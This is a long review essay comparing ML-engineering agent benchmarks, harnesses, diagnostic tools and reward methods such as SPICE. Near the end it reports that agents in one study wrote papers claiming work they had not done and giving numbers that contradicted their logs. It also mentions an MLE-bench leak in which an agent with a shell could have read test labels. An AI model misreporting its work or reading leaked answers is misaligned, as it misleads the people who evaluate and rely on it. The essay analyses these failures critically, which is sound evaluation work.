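*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results on MLE-bench Lite, 22 competitions from the easier part of the benchmark. Each agent had 12 hours and one GPU. The researchers ran most of the models both in their own harness and in a general coding agent, either Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.

| Model | Medal rate, MLExpert harness | Medal rate, general coding agent |
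|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.7% | 68.2% |
| MLExpert | 72.7% | 69.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 68.2% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro Preview | 63.6% | Not tested |
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| Ornith-1.5 | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 37.9% | 42.4% |

Five models did better with the MLExpert harness, three did worse, and one did equally well. The harness's average advantage across the nine models was about two percentage points, less than half of what one competition adds to a score. Scores varied much more between models, from 37.9% to 77.3% in the same harness.

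This harness has tools for writing and editing code, running experiments, keeping plans and returning to earlier solutions. One tool marks a solution as unreliable if its validation score seems too good, for example because of data leakage. Again, none of the tools does the data processing or modelling. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B further on machine-learning tasks to produce MLExpert, which raised the medal rate from 37.9% to 72.7%. The tools stayed the same, so the gain came from better use of code and experiments.

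Medal rates and percentiles measure different things, but these results are clearly much better than those of ML-Tool-Bench's tool-calling methods, none of which had an overall median percentile above 21 on Kaggle's own leaderboards. They also came from newer models and far more expensive runs. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that a 24-hour Malena run with GLM 5.2 costs about $12 for the language model and $24 to $85 for the hardware. A ReAct run in ML-Tool-Bench costs about 14 cents.

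### Code that calls the tools

Agents don't have to choose between the two approaches. They can write a program that calls purpose-built tools as ordinary functions. With ML-Tool-Bench's tools, part of such a program might look like this:

```python
for fit in (fit_xgboost_classifier,
            fit_lightgbm_classifier,
            fit_catboost_classifier):
    model = fit(X_train, y_train)
    evaluate_classification_model(model, X_valid, y_valid)
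```

This replaces six separate tool calls. The tables stay in the program's variables, so the agent doesn't need a scratchpad.

In *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) compared this method with direct calls on ten MCP servers. Their 34 tasks included mathematics, unit conversion and Wikipedia searches, with up to three servers per task. In the direct version, the model makes one call at a time. In the code version, it finds the relevant tools, writes a program that calls them and receives only the final result. If the program fails, the model can revise the code and try again.

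Writing code used fewer tokens, took less time on average and needed far fewer turns than calling tools directly. Direct calling often took dozens of turns, while an agent writing code needed only one program for most tasks. Three GPT-4o judges gave the two methods similar scores for task completion on most configurations. The savings were larger on tasks with several servers, because direct calling keeps adding tool descriptions and results to the text the model reads.

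The code version did worse on some tasks with three servers, usually because of a mistake in the overall plan, such as a missing condition. An agent that calls tools one at a time can notice an unexpected result and change course, whereas a program has to include the alternatives from the start. Felendler and colleagues therefore recommend code for structured work with many calls, and direct calls for tasks that require judgement after each result.

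In a machine-learning workflow, fitting five models and comparing their scores is easy to put in a loop, but choosing which features to create often depends on what the agent sees in the data. The agent could inspect the table first, write a program for the next few steps and then look at the results. AutoKaggle's agents also called tools from code, but nobody appears to have compared direct calls with programs that use the same tools on ML-Tool-Bench. That comparison would separate the effect of the tools from the effect of having to call them one by one.

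### What typed tools still offer

Chittepu and colleagues write that tools improve reliability and safety because the agent can take only approved actions. Their comparison contradicts the claim about reliability, at least for tabular Kaggle tasks, and they didn't test safety.

The general idea that restricting actions reduces risk has better support. Felendler and colleagues demonstrated two attacks that worked when the agent ran generated code but not when it called the same tools directly. Another example is one of the leaks in MLE-bench, where the test files for a gesture-recognition task contained the correct labels in MATLAB format. An agent with a shell could have read them. ML-Tool-Bench's `read_data` opens only CSV tables, so an agent limited to it could not have read the labels, but it could not have done the task either.

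Restricting an agent to typed tools doesn't guarantee security. `read_data` accepts a file path, so it could load a CSV file of test answers if the benchmark left one accessible. `load_model` uses pickle, a Python file format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. Code execution can also be restricted. Brilliantov and colleagues allowed only a short list of commands, but the list included Python, which can do most of what the other commands do. With either approach, security depends mainly on which files and systems the program can access.

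Tool calls also produce a structured log, which ML-Tool-Bench's harness uses in its stage checks. Rewards based on those checks greatly helped GPT-4.1-mini, but ReAct-Code finished a larger share of its runs without those rewards. A harness can also keep good records when agents write code. Du and colleagues' harness stores the program and output of every experiment.

A person may still find a list of named calls easier to review than a long script. For example, if a log contains `fillna_with_median` on the joined table, a reviewer can see at once that the test rows affected the training data. None of these studies measured whether reviewers find errors faster or more often in tool logs than in scripts. Researchers could test this by planting the same mistakes in tool logs and equivalent scripts, then asking data scientists to find them.

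## Do diagnostic tools help, and can agents be trained to use them?

An agent that can run code can compute a column's range or count its missing values with a line of Python. A diagnostic tool that does the same adds little capability, but it might make the agent more likely to check. In experiments with the MLToolBench diagnostic suite, Yu and colleagues found no clear benefit for models that were only given such tools, but a large benefit for one model they trained to use them. The evidence is strongest on tasks that closely resemble the training tasks.

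### Two mistakes that a check could prevent

Yu and colleagues motivate the suite with two schematic cases. In one, an agent has to sort research papers by topic. Links connect related papers, but the starter code uses a plain neural network that ignores them. The agent switches to GraphSAGE, which combines each paper's features with those of linked papers, without first checking whether the features are on comparable scales. If poor scaling is the problem, the switch may not fix it.

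In the other case, an agent accepts a better validation score without comparing it with a simple baseline. If 90% of the rows belong to one class, always predicting that class gives 90% accuracy, so a model that improves from 85% to 89% is still worse than a constant guess. Counting the rows in each class would reveal this.

Earlier benchmarks recorded similar behaviour in real runs. MLE-bench gave agents a tool to check their submission files, but Chan and colleagues found that agents didn't always use it, even though their prompts encouraged them to. With GPT-4o in the best of three harnesses, 71% of runs made a submission, but only 55% made a valid one.

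### Tasks with planted faults

The agents work in the coding environment of *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024), where they edit files and run scripts. Yu and colleagues compare this environment with a version that adds the diagnostic tools. Each run ends after 50 steps or one hour, and succeeds if the agent improves enough on the starter code.

There are 80 training tasks, 25 in-domain test tasks and 10 out-of-domain test tasks, spread evenly over images, text, tables, time series and graphs. The training tasks come from 20 templates with four versions each. One version is healthy, and the other three each have a planted fault. For example, `tab-spaceship`, presumably based on Spaceship Titanic, has faulty versions labelled "numeric missing sentinel", "categorical missing collision" and "column order mismatch". The agent doesn't see the labels.

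The in-domain tasks use the training templates with new data. According to the paper's task list, all 25 also repeat a version of their template that appears in the training set. A trained agent could therefore remember which faults to expect, although it would still have to work out which of the four versions it was facing. The out-of-domain tasks have new data sources or prediction targets, such as mammograms and cryptocurrency prices, but five of their eight planted faults have labels that also occur in training.

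### Giving models the tools without training

Each model ran every test task ten times, which gives 250 in-domain and 100 out-of-domain runs per condition. These are the success rates before any training on the suite:

| Model | In-domain, no diagnostics | In-domain, with diagnostics | Out-of-domain, no diagnostics | Out-of-domain, with diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 65.2% | 61.2% | 52% | 46% |
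| Claude Sonnet 5 | 64.8% | 62.4% | 45% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 57.2% | 49.2% | 36% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 45.2% | 40.4% | 34% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.4% | 35.6% | 29% | 31% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.4% | 24.8% | 23% | 20% |

The drops for Gemini and Claude could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference between two in-domain rates is about four points if the runs are independent. Across all six models, in-domain successes fell from 728 to 684 out of 1,500, which is weak evidence of harm and no evidence that access alone helps.

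The harm from diagnostic tools seems more likely to come from a longer tool list and steps spent on unhelpful checks than from the effort of calling tools at all, because Yu and colleagues' agents have to make tool calls with or without the diagnostics. That effort can lower accuracy in other settings, as Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Tools All We Need?*, using school maths problems padded with irrelevant text. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% by reasoning alone, 76.6% with a calculator tool, and 48.8% when the tool returned nothing useful. The calculator's results therefore made up for only part of the accuracy lost to the calling procedure.

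Hints changed the result for Gemini. They contained the main ideas of a solution but not the full solution:

| What Gemini received | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 65.2% | 52% |
| Diagnostic tools | 61.2% | 46% |
| Hints | 68.4% | 56% |
| Both | 74.4% | 65% |

The tools lowered Gemini's in-domain score by four points without hints and raised it by six with hints. The hints may have taught the model how to use the tools. But if they also named particular diagnostics, as the guidance for collecting training runs did, part of each hint would have been useless without the tools.

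### Debuggers that agents leave unused

Software debugging offers a close parallel. *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 direct access to a debugger, which can pause a running program and inspect its variables. The share of Java bugs the model fixed fell from 75.7% to 64.5%. It used the debugger on only 17 of 186 bugs and fixed 14 of those, compared with 11 without access to it. The entire loss therefore came from the other 169 bugs, where its fixes fell from about 130 to 106. As in *When Tools Get in the Way*, adding a tool to the list may have been enough to change the model's behaviour. However, results for GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed, so the effect may be specific to Sonnet.

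Garg and Huang then gave the debugger to a second agent, which the main agent had to consult before it could make any edits. Sonnet's success rate rose to 85.5%. But in 17 of 50 failed GPT-5 runs that they examined, the main agent made a wrong or incomplete fix even though the debugging agent had answered correctly.

Forced use doesn't always help either. *Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) adopted a similar rule because its agents kept editing files without inspecting the program. Replacing the shell with a debugger lowered the share of tasks solved from 56.7% to 49.6% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and from 56.7% to 40.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding a debugger alongside the shell didn't improve results.

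An agent may also be right not to use a tool. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted single-line faults in short programs and tested three newer models. By reading the code alone, the models located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults in the original programs. On rewritten versions, with a debugger available, they used it in at most 6.2% of runs and more often just ran the program. But an agent can't tell from code alone that a data file contains very few examples of one class, so machine-learning agents may need to use diagnostic tools more often.

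### Learning from guided runs

Magnuson and colleagues mention another project, SWE-PDB, in which training improved both debugger use and repair rates. Yu and colleagues tried the same general idea on two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The first stage was imitation:

1. A language model read each training task, its reference solution and the way the researchers had generated it. It then wrote guidance on what to inspect and how to respond to each possible finding.
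2. Gemini 3.6 Flash attempted each of the 80 tasks 100 times with this guidance and the diagnostic tools.
3. The researchers kept about 6,700 of the 8,000 trajectories, after dropping failures and near-duplicates and checking a 5% sample by hand.
4. They removed the guidance and trained each Qwen model to reproduce what Gemini had written, including its tool calls.

For an image task, the guidance might tell Gemini to check the pixel values, the number of images per class and whether cropping had cut off the objects. Gemini should then correct any pixel values that were on the wrong scale. If the checks found no problems, it should leave the preprocessing alone and work on the training settings. Qwen was given Gemini's checks, their results and the edits that followed, but not the guidance.

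Qwen was then trained on the training tasks with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's attempts and adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Each of the 100 updates used eight attempts at each of eight tasks, for a total of 6,400 attempts.

Training an agent over thousands of attempts requires small tasks. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cut the average time to run an agent's code from almost 200 seconds to under 15 by generating tasks with 50 to 200 training samples. If each of 6,400 attempts ran code ten times, total computing time would fall from about 148 days to about 11.

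### Why rewarding success isn't enough

The simplest reward is 1 if a run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If an agent makes a useful check early in a run but later fails because of an unrelated mistake, a reward based only on the final result discourages the check as well as the mistake.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how this can make training discourage tool calls in general. Suppose two attempts have the same number of turns. One succeeds with four tool calls and gets a credit of +1 per call, and the other fails with six calls and gets −1 per call. The total credit for tool calls is 4 − 6 = −2, even though half the attempts succeeded. Failed attempts often contain more calls because models tend to retry after an error. When the researchers trained a small Qwen model on maths with this kind of reward, it kept using tools about as often, but fewer of its calls ran successfully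 and its accuracy eventually fell.

Yu and colleagues saw a different decline, in the variety of tools the 35B model used. After imitation training, the model made seven diagnostic calls per run with four different tools. Training with only the success reward increased the calls to nine but cut the number of different tools to two. The model also became much less likely to inspect data or verify code.

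### How SPICE scores a tool call

SPICE, short for Solution-Privileged Information Credit Estimation, adds a small reward or penalty for each tool call. It uses summaries of solutions that have already worked on the training task. A frozen copy of the model calculates how likely it would be to make the same call with and without a summary in its prompt. In simplified form, for one summary and a call of *n* tokens:

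score = (1/n) × [log P(call | history, summary) − log P(call | history)]

Suppose the agent working on the research papers calls a tool that checks feature scales. The call has five tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 0.10. A successful solution scaled the features and kept the original network. With that summary in the prompt, the probability rises to 0.30:

score = (1/5) × ln(0.30 / 0.10) ≈ 0.22

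If the same summary lowers the probability of a five-token call to train GraphSAGE from 0.20 to 0.05, the call's score is (1/5) × ln(0.05 / 0.20) ≈ −0.28. The training program averages each call's score over up to eight summaries and multiplies the average by a constant, β. With β = 0.5, the result is +0.11 for the check and −0.14 for the GraphSAGE call.

Each turn's credit is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the run, minus the average total for the eight attempts at the task. If half the attempts succeed and there are no SPICE rewards, every turn in a failed run gets −0.5. An extra 0.11 for the check would raise its credit to −0.39, ignoring the slight change in the average, so training would still discourage the check, but less. In a successful run, the check's credit would rise from 0.50 to 0.61.

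A check gets credit if a model with access to a working solution judges it sensible, regardless of what the tool returns or whether the agent uses the result. The agent is not given the summaries during training or testing.

Yu and colleagues compared SPICE with an adapted version of TIPS, an earlier method that measures how much a tool call and its result raise the likelihood of the solution summary. A check of feature scales may be useful without making that summary much more likely, so TIPS can undervalue the check.

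### What each stage of training added

The diagnostic tools were available throughout this comparison:

| Training | Qwen3-8B, in-domain | Qwen3-8B, out-of-domain | Qwen3.5-35B, in-domain | Qwen3.5-35B, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 20% | 35.6% | 31% |
| Imitation | 38.4% | 32% | 44.4% | 41% |
| Imitation, then success reward only | 39.2% | 33% | 48.0% | 44% |
| Imitation, then success reward and TIPS | 44.4% | 35% | 55.2% | 45% |
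| Imitation, then success reward and SPICE | 52.4% | 36% | 69.2% | 48% |

The full training nearly doubled the 35B Qwen model's in-domain success rate, raising it above Gemini's and Claude's rates without hints. The comparison isn't fair, since only Qwen was trained on these templates.

SPICE helped mainly on in-domain tasks, where it raised the 35B model's success rate by 21.2 points over the success reward alone, or 53 more successful runs out of 250. On out-of-domain tasks it added four successful runs out of 100, which could be chance. Imitation produced most of the out-of-domain gain, 10 of the 17 points for the 35B model and 12 of the 16 for the 8B model. Every in-domain task repeats a template and version from training, so SPICE may have taught the agents more about those particular faults than about diagnosis in general.

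Some of the improvement from training had little to do with diagnostic tools. When Yu and colleagues removed the tools at test time, the fully trained 35B model still solved 51.2% of in-domain tasks, up from 34.4% before training, and the 8B model solved 49.2%, up from 24.4%. With the tools available, both models made about 11 diagnostic calls per run, but the tools added 18 points for the 35B model and only 3.2 for the 8B model, so the number of calls is a poor measure of how well a model uses them.

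The low starting scores are also odd, because DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model from 2023, beat Qwen3.5-35B before training by more than 20 points. Perhaps Qwen at first had trouble with the environment's call format or time limits, and training corrected this as well as how it diagnosed problems.

### Do agents act on what the tools return?

To test this, Yu and colleagues randomly chose one diagnostic result in each run and restarted the run from that point in three ways. The agent received the original result, a paraphrase with the same facts, or a masked version in the same format with the measurements and conclusions removed. Later tool calls worked normally.

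| 35B model, in-domain | Original result | Paraphrased | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success reward only | 48.0% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| With SPICE | 69.2% | 68.4% | 54.4% |

Masking the results lowered the SPICE model's score by 14.8 points, while paraphrasing them lowered it by only 0.8. This is good evidence that the content of the results affects what the agent does, so memorizing the training faults alone is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

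It is surprising, though, that hiding one result out of about 11 lowered performance nearly as much as removing all the diagnostic tools, which lowered it by 18 points, especially since the agent could have called the same tool again. Besides withholding information, marking a result "unavailable" may have confused the agent. The paraphrase doesn't control for that because it looks like an ordinary result. A better test would return a plausible but false measurement, for example that the features are already on the same scale, and check whether the agent then skips scaling them.

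The smaller effect on the model trained with only the success reward is hard to interpret because that model used different tools and reached different states, and because runs without any diagnostic call were unchanged in all three conditions.

In another control, Yu and colleagues tested whether SPICE rewards have to go to the right calls. They shuffled the scores among calls of the same broad type within each task, keeping diagnostic calls separate from calls that edit or run code. In-domain success fell from 69.2% to 59.2%, still well above the 48.0% for the success reward alone, so about half of SPICE's advantage remained. This may be because shuffling preserves the average score of each type of call, so if diagnostic calls tend to score well, the agent can still learn to make more of them. The other half seems to come from rewarding particular calls.

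### Missing training runs and a missing control

Yu and colleagues tested each trained model ten times per task but didn't repeat the training. The ten runs measure how much one trained model's results vary, but a second training run might produce a noticeably better or worse model. When they hid a random 20% of the diagnostic tools in each training attempt, the 35B model's in-domain score fell from 69.2% to 58.0%, even though all the tools were available in the test. The missing tools may have caused the whole drop, or part of it may be ordinary variation between training runs.

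They also acknowledge that all 35 test tasks are synthetic and that they haven't tested transfer to natural machine-learning projects. SPICE needs verified solutions, which a person or model must find first. It also used more computation than the success reward alone, because it scores every call with and without the summaries. β limits the typical reward for one call but not the total, so a failed run with many well-scored calls could in principle receive more total reward than a short successful one. This would encourage needless checks.

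The paper includes no agent trained with the same reinforcement learning but without diagnostic tools, although training one would be possible because SPICE can also score edits and code runs. The closest comparison is at the imitation stage, where training on guided demonstrations with the tools beat training on unguided demonstrations without them by 5.2 in-domain points for the 35B model and 13.2 for the 8B model. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the tools from that of the guidance. Removing the tools from an agent that has learned to rely on them wouldn't show how an agent trained without them would perform either, because that agent might have learned to write its own checks in Python.

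## Do the results carry over to machine-learning work outside the benchmark?

There is stronger evidence that agents' rankings on a benchmark carry over to similar tasks elsewhere than that their scores do. When the test cases change, scores usually fall, sometimes by a lot, but clearly stronger models tend to stay ahead of weaker ones. All of these tests also leave out large parts of machine-learning work, such as deciding what to predict.

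### From bearings to motors

Li and colleagues report that agents completed 84.1% of PHMForge's "in-distribution" scenarios but only 42.7% after "zero-shot transfer" from diagnosing bearings to diagnosing motors. Zero-shot normally means a model gets no examples of the new task, but these agents weren't trained on bearings either, so it's unclear what they were transferring. They may have applied a fault classifier trained on bearing data to motors, in which case the classifier caused much of the drop. Or they may just have attempted the motor tasks, in which case the result compares two sets of tasks without any transfer.

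The numbers are also hard to reconstruct. PHMForge has only five motor scenarios, so three runs of each would give 15 results, and no number of successes out of 15 comes to 42.7%. The 84.1% may cover much more than bearings, since it is close to Claude Opus 4.6's 80.8% on the whole benchmark.

The paper's accuracy figures for fault classification are more useful because they include published reference methods:

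| Equipment | Agent's accuracy | Reference accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 87.2% | 91.3% | −4.1 points |
| Motors | 71.4% | 83.6% | −12.2 points |

The agent's accuracy is 15.8 points lower on motors than on bearings, but the reference accuracy is also 7.7 points lower. About half of the agent's drop therefore seems to come from motors being harder to diagnose. They may be harder partly because there is less data. The two motor data sets have 30 and 40 records, while the largest bearing set used for fault classification has 21,786. The agent still trails the reference by more on motors than on bearings, but five scenarios are too few to show how large the gap would be on motors in general.

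### Judging a leaderboard by its predictions

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on PHMForge, use the drop from bearings to motors in a broader argument about leaderboards in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. They argue that a leaderboard is meant to help people choose an agent for a job, and that the job will include cases the leaderboard doesn't. A good average score therefore matters only if it predicts performance on those new cases. They want researchers to check a benchmark's predictive validity, meaning whether the agents that rank highest on it also rank highest under changed conditions.

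They measure it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* agents without ties, where *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

ML-Tool-Bench's results provide a small example. The table ranks its five planning methods by their number of valid runs with each language model:

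| Method | Rank with GPT-4o | Rank with GPT-4.1-mini | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical MCTS | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| LATS | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MCTS-Shaped | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| ReAct | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| MCTS-Outcome | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. Two random orderings of five methods would agree at least this well about 12% of the time, so this fairly high correlation could be due to chance. LATS came second with GPT-4o but would have been a poor choice for GPT-4.1-mini.

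Patel and colleagues propose three tests, from the mildest change to the strongest:

1. Rank the agents on some of a benchmark's scenarios and check the ranking on the rest.
2. Rank them on some types of equipment, such as chillers, and check the ranking on another, such as hydraulic pumps.
3. Reword the requests without changing the task, for example by renaming a machine, shifting the dates or adding irrelevant details.

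They commit to treating their position as refuted if controlled experiments don't meet four conditions. For example, the correlation must be below 0.85 in at least two of the three tests, and the top three agents must drop out of the top five in at least 10% of splits.

Patel and colleagues haven't run these experiments. Their main evidence is a 2025 competition with 149 teams on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark for industrial maintenance agents. Among 20 teams in the planning track, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69, and the average score was 11.3 points lower on the hidden test. Among 13 teams in the execution track, the correlation was −0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.64 to 0.45. They call the execution result only suggestive.

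A low correlation can arise even if the change in conditions affected all agents equally. If the teams are about equally good, small random differences will reorder them even on very similar tasks. That could well have happened here, since the 20 planning teams had only eight distinct public scores.

In PHMForge, the 80.6% and 48.6% figures are both for informally worded requests, and the difference is between an agent with battery tools and one with retrieved text. Patel and colleagues also cite these figures, mistakenly, as a drop when users word requests informally.

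Their practical proposal has a problem too. They want to rank agents by predictive validity, but a correlation describes a whole leaderboard, so a single agent can't have one. For individual agents, they suggest a different score:

PV = α × mean score − β × variation in rank across the three tests − γ × interquartile range of scenario scores

The interquartile range is the spread of the middle half of the scores. If each scenario is passed or failed, as in PHMForge, this range is 0 for an agent that solves more than three-quarters of the scenarios or fewer than one-quarter, and 1 for nearly every agent in between. Claude Opus 4.6, at 80.8%, would therefore get no penalty, and neither would an agent that solved only 10%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 64.6%, would get the full penalty. Patel and colleagues leave the weights and the form of the score open, so they could still fix this. Reporting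 the average and the results of the three tests separately would be simpler.

### OWE-Bench hides the final test

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence on how scores change. The benchmark, which the company Mercor released in November 2026, has 26 engineering tasks, six of them in machine learning. Agents have 4 to 18 hours to write code for each task. They get a starting solution and some data, examples or tests, but the final score comes from hidden cases that they can't inspect or query.

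A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology could achieve. Fourteen models attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest overall average, 54.6%. It also led on the machine-learning tasks, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 53.2%.

For 21 tasks, the researchers also scored each final solution on the cases the agent had been given. They call the difference between this development score and the hidden score the deployment gap. It averaged 17.6 points over all 21 tasks and 15.2 over the five machine-learning tasks included. (They left out the sixth, which involves speeding up part of a language model, because scoring the provided cases would have cost too much.)

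| Machine-learning task | Average hidden score | Hidden score of the attempt with the best development score | Deployment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise bearing faults on new machines | 33.1% | 33.1% | 66.9 points |
| Train a language model to solve chess puzzles | 25.5% | 35.0% | 0.1 |
| Speed up how a language model reads its stored context | 34.0% | 44.6% | 0.0 |
| Train a language model to handle longer texts | 32.5% | 41.2% | 7.3 |
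| Train a small model that drafts words for a larger one | 25.4% | 30.9% | 1.9 |

Nearly all of the 15.2-point average gap between development and hidden scores comes from the bearing-fault task. The gap averages only 2.3 points on the other four machine-learning tasks, so development scores were a good guide to hidden scores there. Submitting the attempt with the best development score also added between 5.5 and 10.6 points on those four tasks.

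The bearing task's hidden test deliberately uses different machines from those on which agents develop their solutions. Every submission got the maximum score on the provided data, but that requires a balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of only 0.375. The researchers chose this threshold because guessing gives 0.125 and the best known method reached 0.36 on the hidden test. Classifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.40 and 0.95 would therefore get the same development score, so the score can't show which version is best, although the underlying accuracy might.

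This is the clearest warning for the tabular benchmarks. ML-Tool-Bench randomly splits the same data into training and test rows, so it resembles the tasks with small gaps. A good score on it doesn't show how a model would do on another company's customers or next year's taxi trips.

Agents are also poor at predicting such drops. Cole and colleagues had each model read the log of its run and forecast the hidden score. All 14 models overestimated it, by 21 points on average. On the bearing task and a satellite-image task with a similar change of conditions, they forecast scores of 75% to 82%, while the actual scores were 24% to 33%. Agents made these forecasts after the run, so the forecasts may differ from what the agents would have forecast when they submitted.

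Extra checking didn't help much either. On two tasks outside machine learning, agents spent another hour working on finished solutions. Some were told to test every change against the provided cases and keep the original unless a change did better. These agents left the solution unchanged 18% of the time, compared with 3% for the others, but their hidden scores were no better. This is unsurprising, because more tests on the same cases can't reveal a problem that appears only on different ones.

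The ranking of models held up much better than the scores. The correlation between the models' average development and hidden scores was 0.96, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.99. By Patel and colleagues' standard, a correlation this high counts against their concern. The two results are compatible, however, because OWE-Bench scores ranged from 1.1% to 54.6%, while many of the competition teams were tied. Even in OWE-Bench, Gemini 4 Argon ranked fifth on the provided cases but eighth on the hidden ones. A leaderboard can therefore reliably separate strong models from weak ones without being a reliable way to choose among the top few.

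The scores are low partly because of how the tasks were selected, so they don't measure the share of engineering work that agents can do. Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which a leading agent got two-thirds of the way to the maximum, and they accepted only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed automated checks.

### Have the models already seen the solutions?

Many Kaggle entrants publish their code, so a language model's training data may include good solutions to a competition. The model's score would then overstate how well it does on a new problem.

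An early test of this came from Li, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *AutoKaggle*. They compared four competitions that began before October 2023, when GPT-4o's training data ended, with four from 2024. Two systems attempted each competition five times:

| System, with GPT-4o | Valid submissions, older competitions | Valid submissions, newer competitions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoKaggle | 18 of 20 (90%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
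| AIDE, another coding agent | 10 of 20 (50%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

AutoKaggle did worse on the newer competitions but AIDE did better, so the table doesn't clearly show that prior exposure helped. Differences between the eight competitions could easily explain both results. For example, AIDE failed all five attempts at one newer competition because the task required several predictions per row. The rate of valid submissions is also a poor test for memorization, which should help more with choosing features and models than with producing a correctly formatted file.

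For ML-Tool-Bench, the competition dates suggest that memory of exact solutions doesn't explain why writing code beat calling tools. Memory could still have contributed to the scores themselves. An agent restricted to typed tools can't copy a remembered program, but it could remember that splitting the cabin code helps on Spaceship Titanic.

PHMForge has the same problem, because all its data sets are public. Li and colleagues kept only those with more than 1,000 downloads and more than 50 citations. These thresholds were a check on quality, but they also favoured data sets that are likely to be discussed in models' training data.

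Knowing standard methods, as engineers are expected to, is different from remembering the answers. In OWE-Bench, five models attempted every task with and without a search engine, and the average task reward differed by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents often named the relevant method before searching. Of 180 ideas they found online and used in a final solution, 132 also appeared in the same model's runs without search. Cole and colleagues conclude that the hard part was adapting known methods to the problem.

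A better test of prior exposure would keep the type of problem and change the details. Researchers could rename the columns, replace the story about a spaceship and generate new rows from a different rule, so that remembered solutions would no longer work. They could also compare a model trained before a competition with one trained after it. The newer model would probably be better in general, so they would need to check whether it improved more on that competition than on others that neither model could have seen.

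### The parts of the job that are missing

ML-Tool-Bench covers only the work between receiving the data files and writing the predictions. The other benchmarks cover slightly different parts of the job:

| Part of the job | ML-Tool-Bench | PHMForge | OWE-Bench's machine-learning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to predict and how to measure success | Given | Given | Given |
| Finding existing data | Given | Required in about 55% of tasks | Given |
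| Collecting or labelling new data | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Training a model | Every task | Some tasks | Four of six tasks |
| Deciding when the work is done | Not tested separately | Not tested separately | Studied directly |
| Coping with changed conditions | Not tested | One unclear experiment | Two of the five tasks in the table above |
| Running and monitoring the finished model | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

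The first row may matter most. One of ML-Tool-Bench's competitions is to predict which customers will leave a bank. In a real bank, someone has to decide whether a customer with an empty account has already left, how far ahead to predict and what the bank will do with the prediction. If the bank plans to phone people, it needs to find customers whom a call might persuade to stay. They aren't necessarily the ones most likely to leave, so an agent could top the leaderboard without solving the bank's problem.

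PHMForge comes closest to covering the business side of machine-learning work, since 20 of its 99 tasks involve costs or safety rules. Its agents monitor machines but not their own models, which also need monitoring once they are deployed. For example, if a city raised its taxi fares, a model trained on the old fares would keep predicting fares that were too low until someone noticed.

Deciding when to stop is easier to test, and OWE-Bench shows that agents don't do it only by judging the quality of their work. Cole and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same aircraft-design task with a stated limit of either four or eight hours. It scored 14.3 points higher with the eight-hour limit, even though 38 of the 48 runs with that limit finished within four hours. Apparently it planned a smaller job with the shorter limit. Two benchmarks with different time limits could therefore give different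 results for the same agent even if it never reaches either limit.

There is also little evidence on whether benchmark rankings match results at work. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data connecting rankings to outcomes such as how often operators override an agent or how many false alarms it raises. To collect such data, companies would have to run several agents on the same work, but this would test predictive validity far more directly than rewording benchmark questions.

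### What the scores say about automating AI research

Machine-learning benchmarks also matter for AI safety, because a model that could do AI research might speed up the development of its successors. High scores are relevant evidence of this ability, since a model that can't train a classifier or debug an experiment is unlikely to be able to run a research programme. But Kaggle competitions supply the question, data and metric, and much of research consists of choosing these.

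Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, set a task closer to research. Ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-up studies to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up must meet. Three of the studies are in scientific machine learning. Nine agents each received the original paper, its code and data, and the proposed direction, then ran experiments and wrote a paper.

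None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons for failing included claims about work the agent hadn't done and numbers that contradicted its logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

The test is strict because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. GPT-6 Astra, the model with the best integrity results, was also the judge, so it may have been more lenient with its own papers. Still, a Kaggle-style benchmark would miss most of these failures because it scores the predictions, and a false account of how they were produced wouldn't lower an agent's score.

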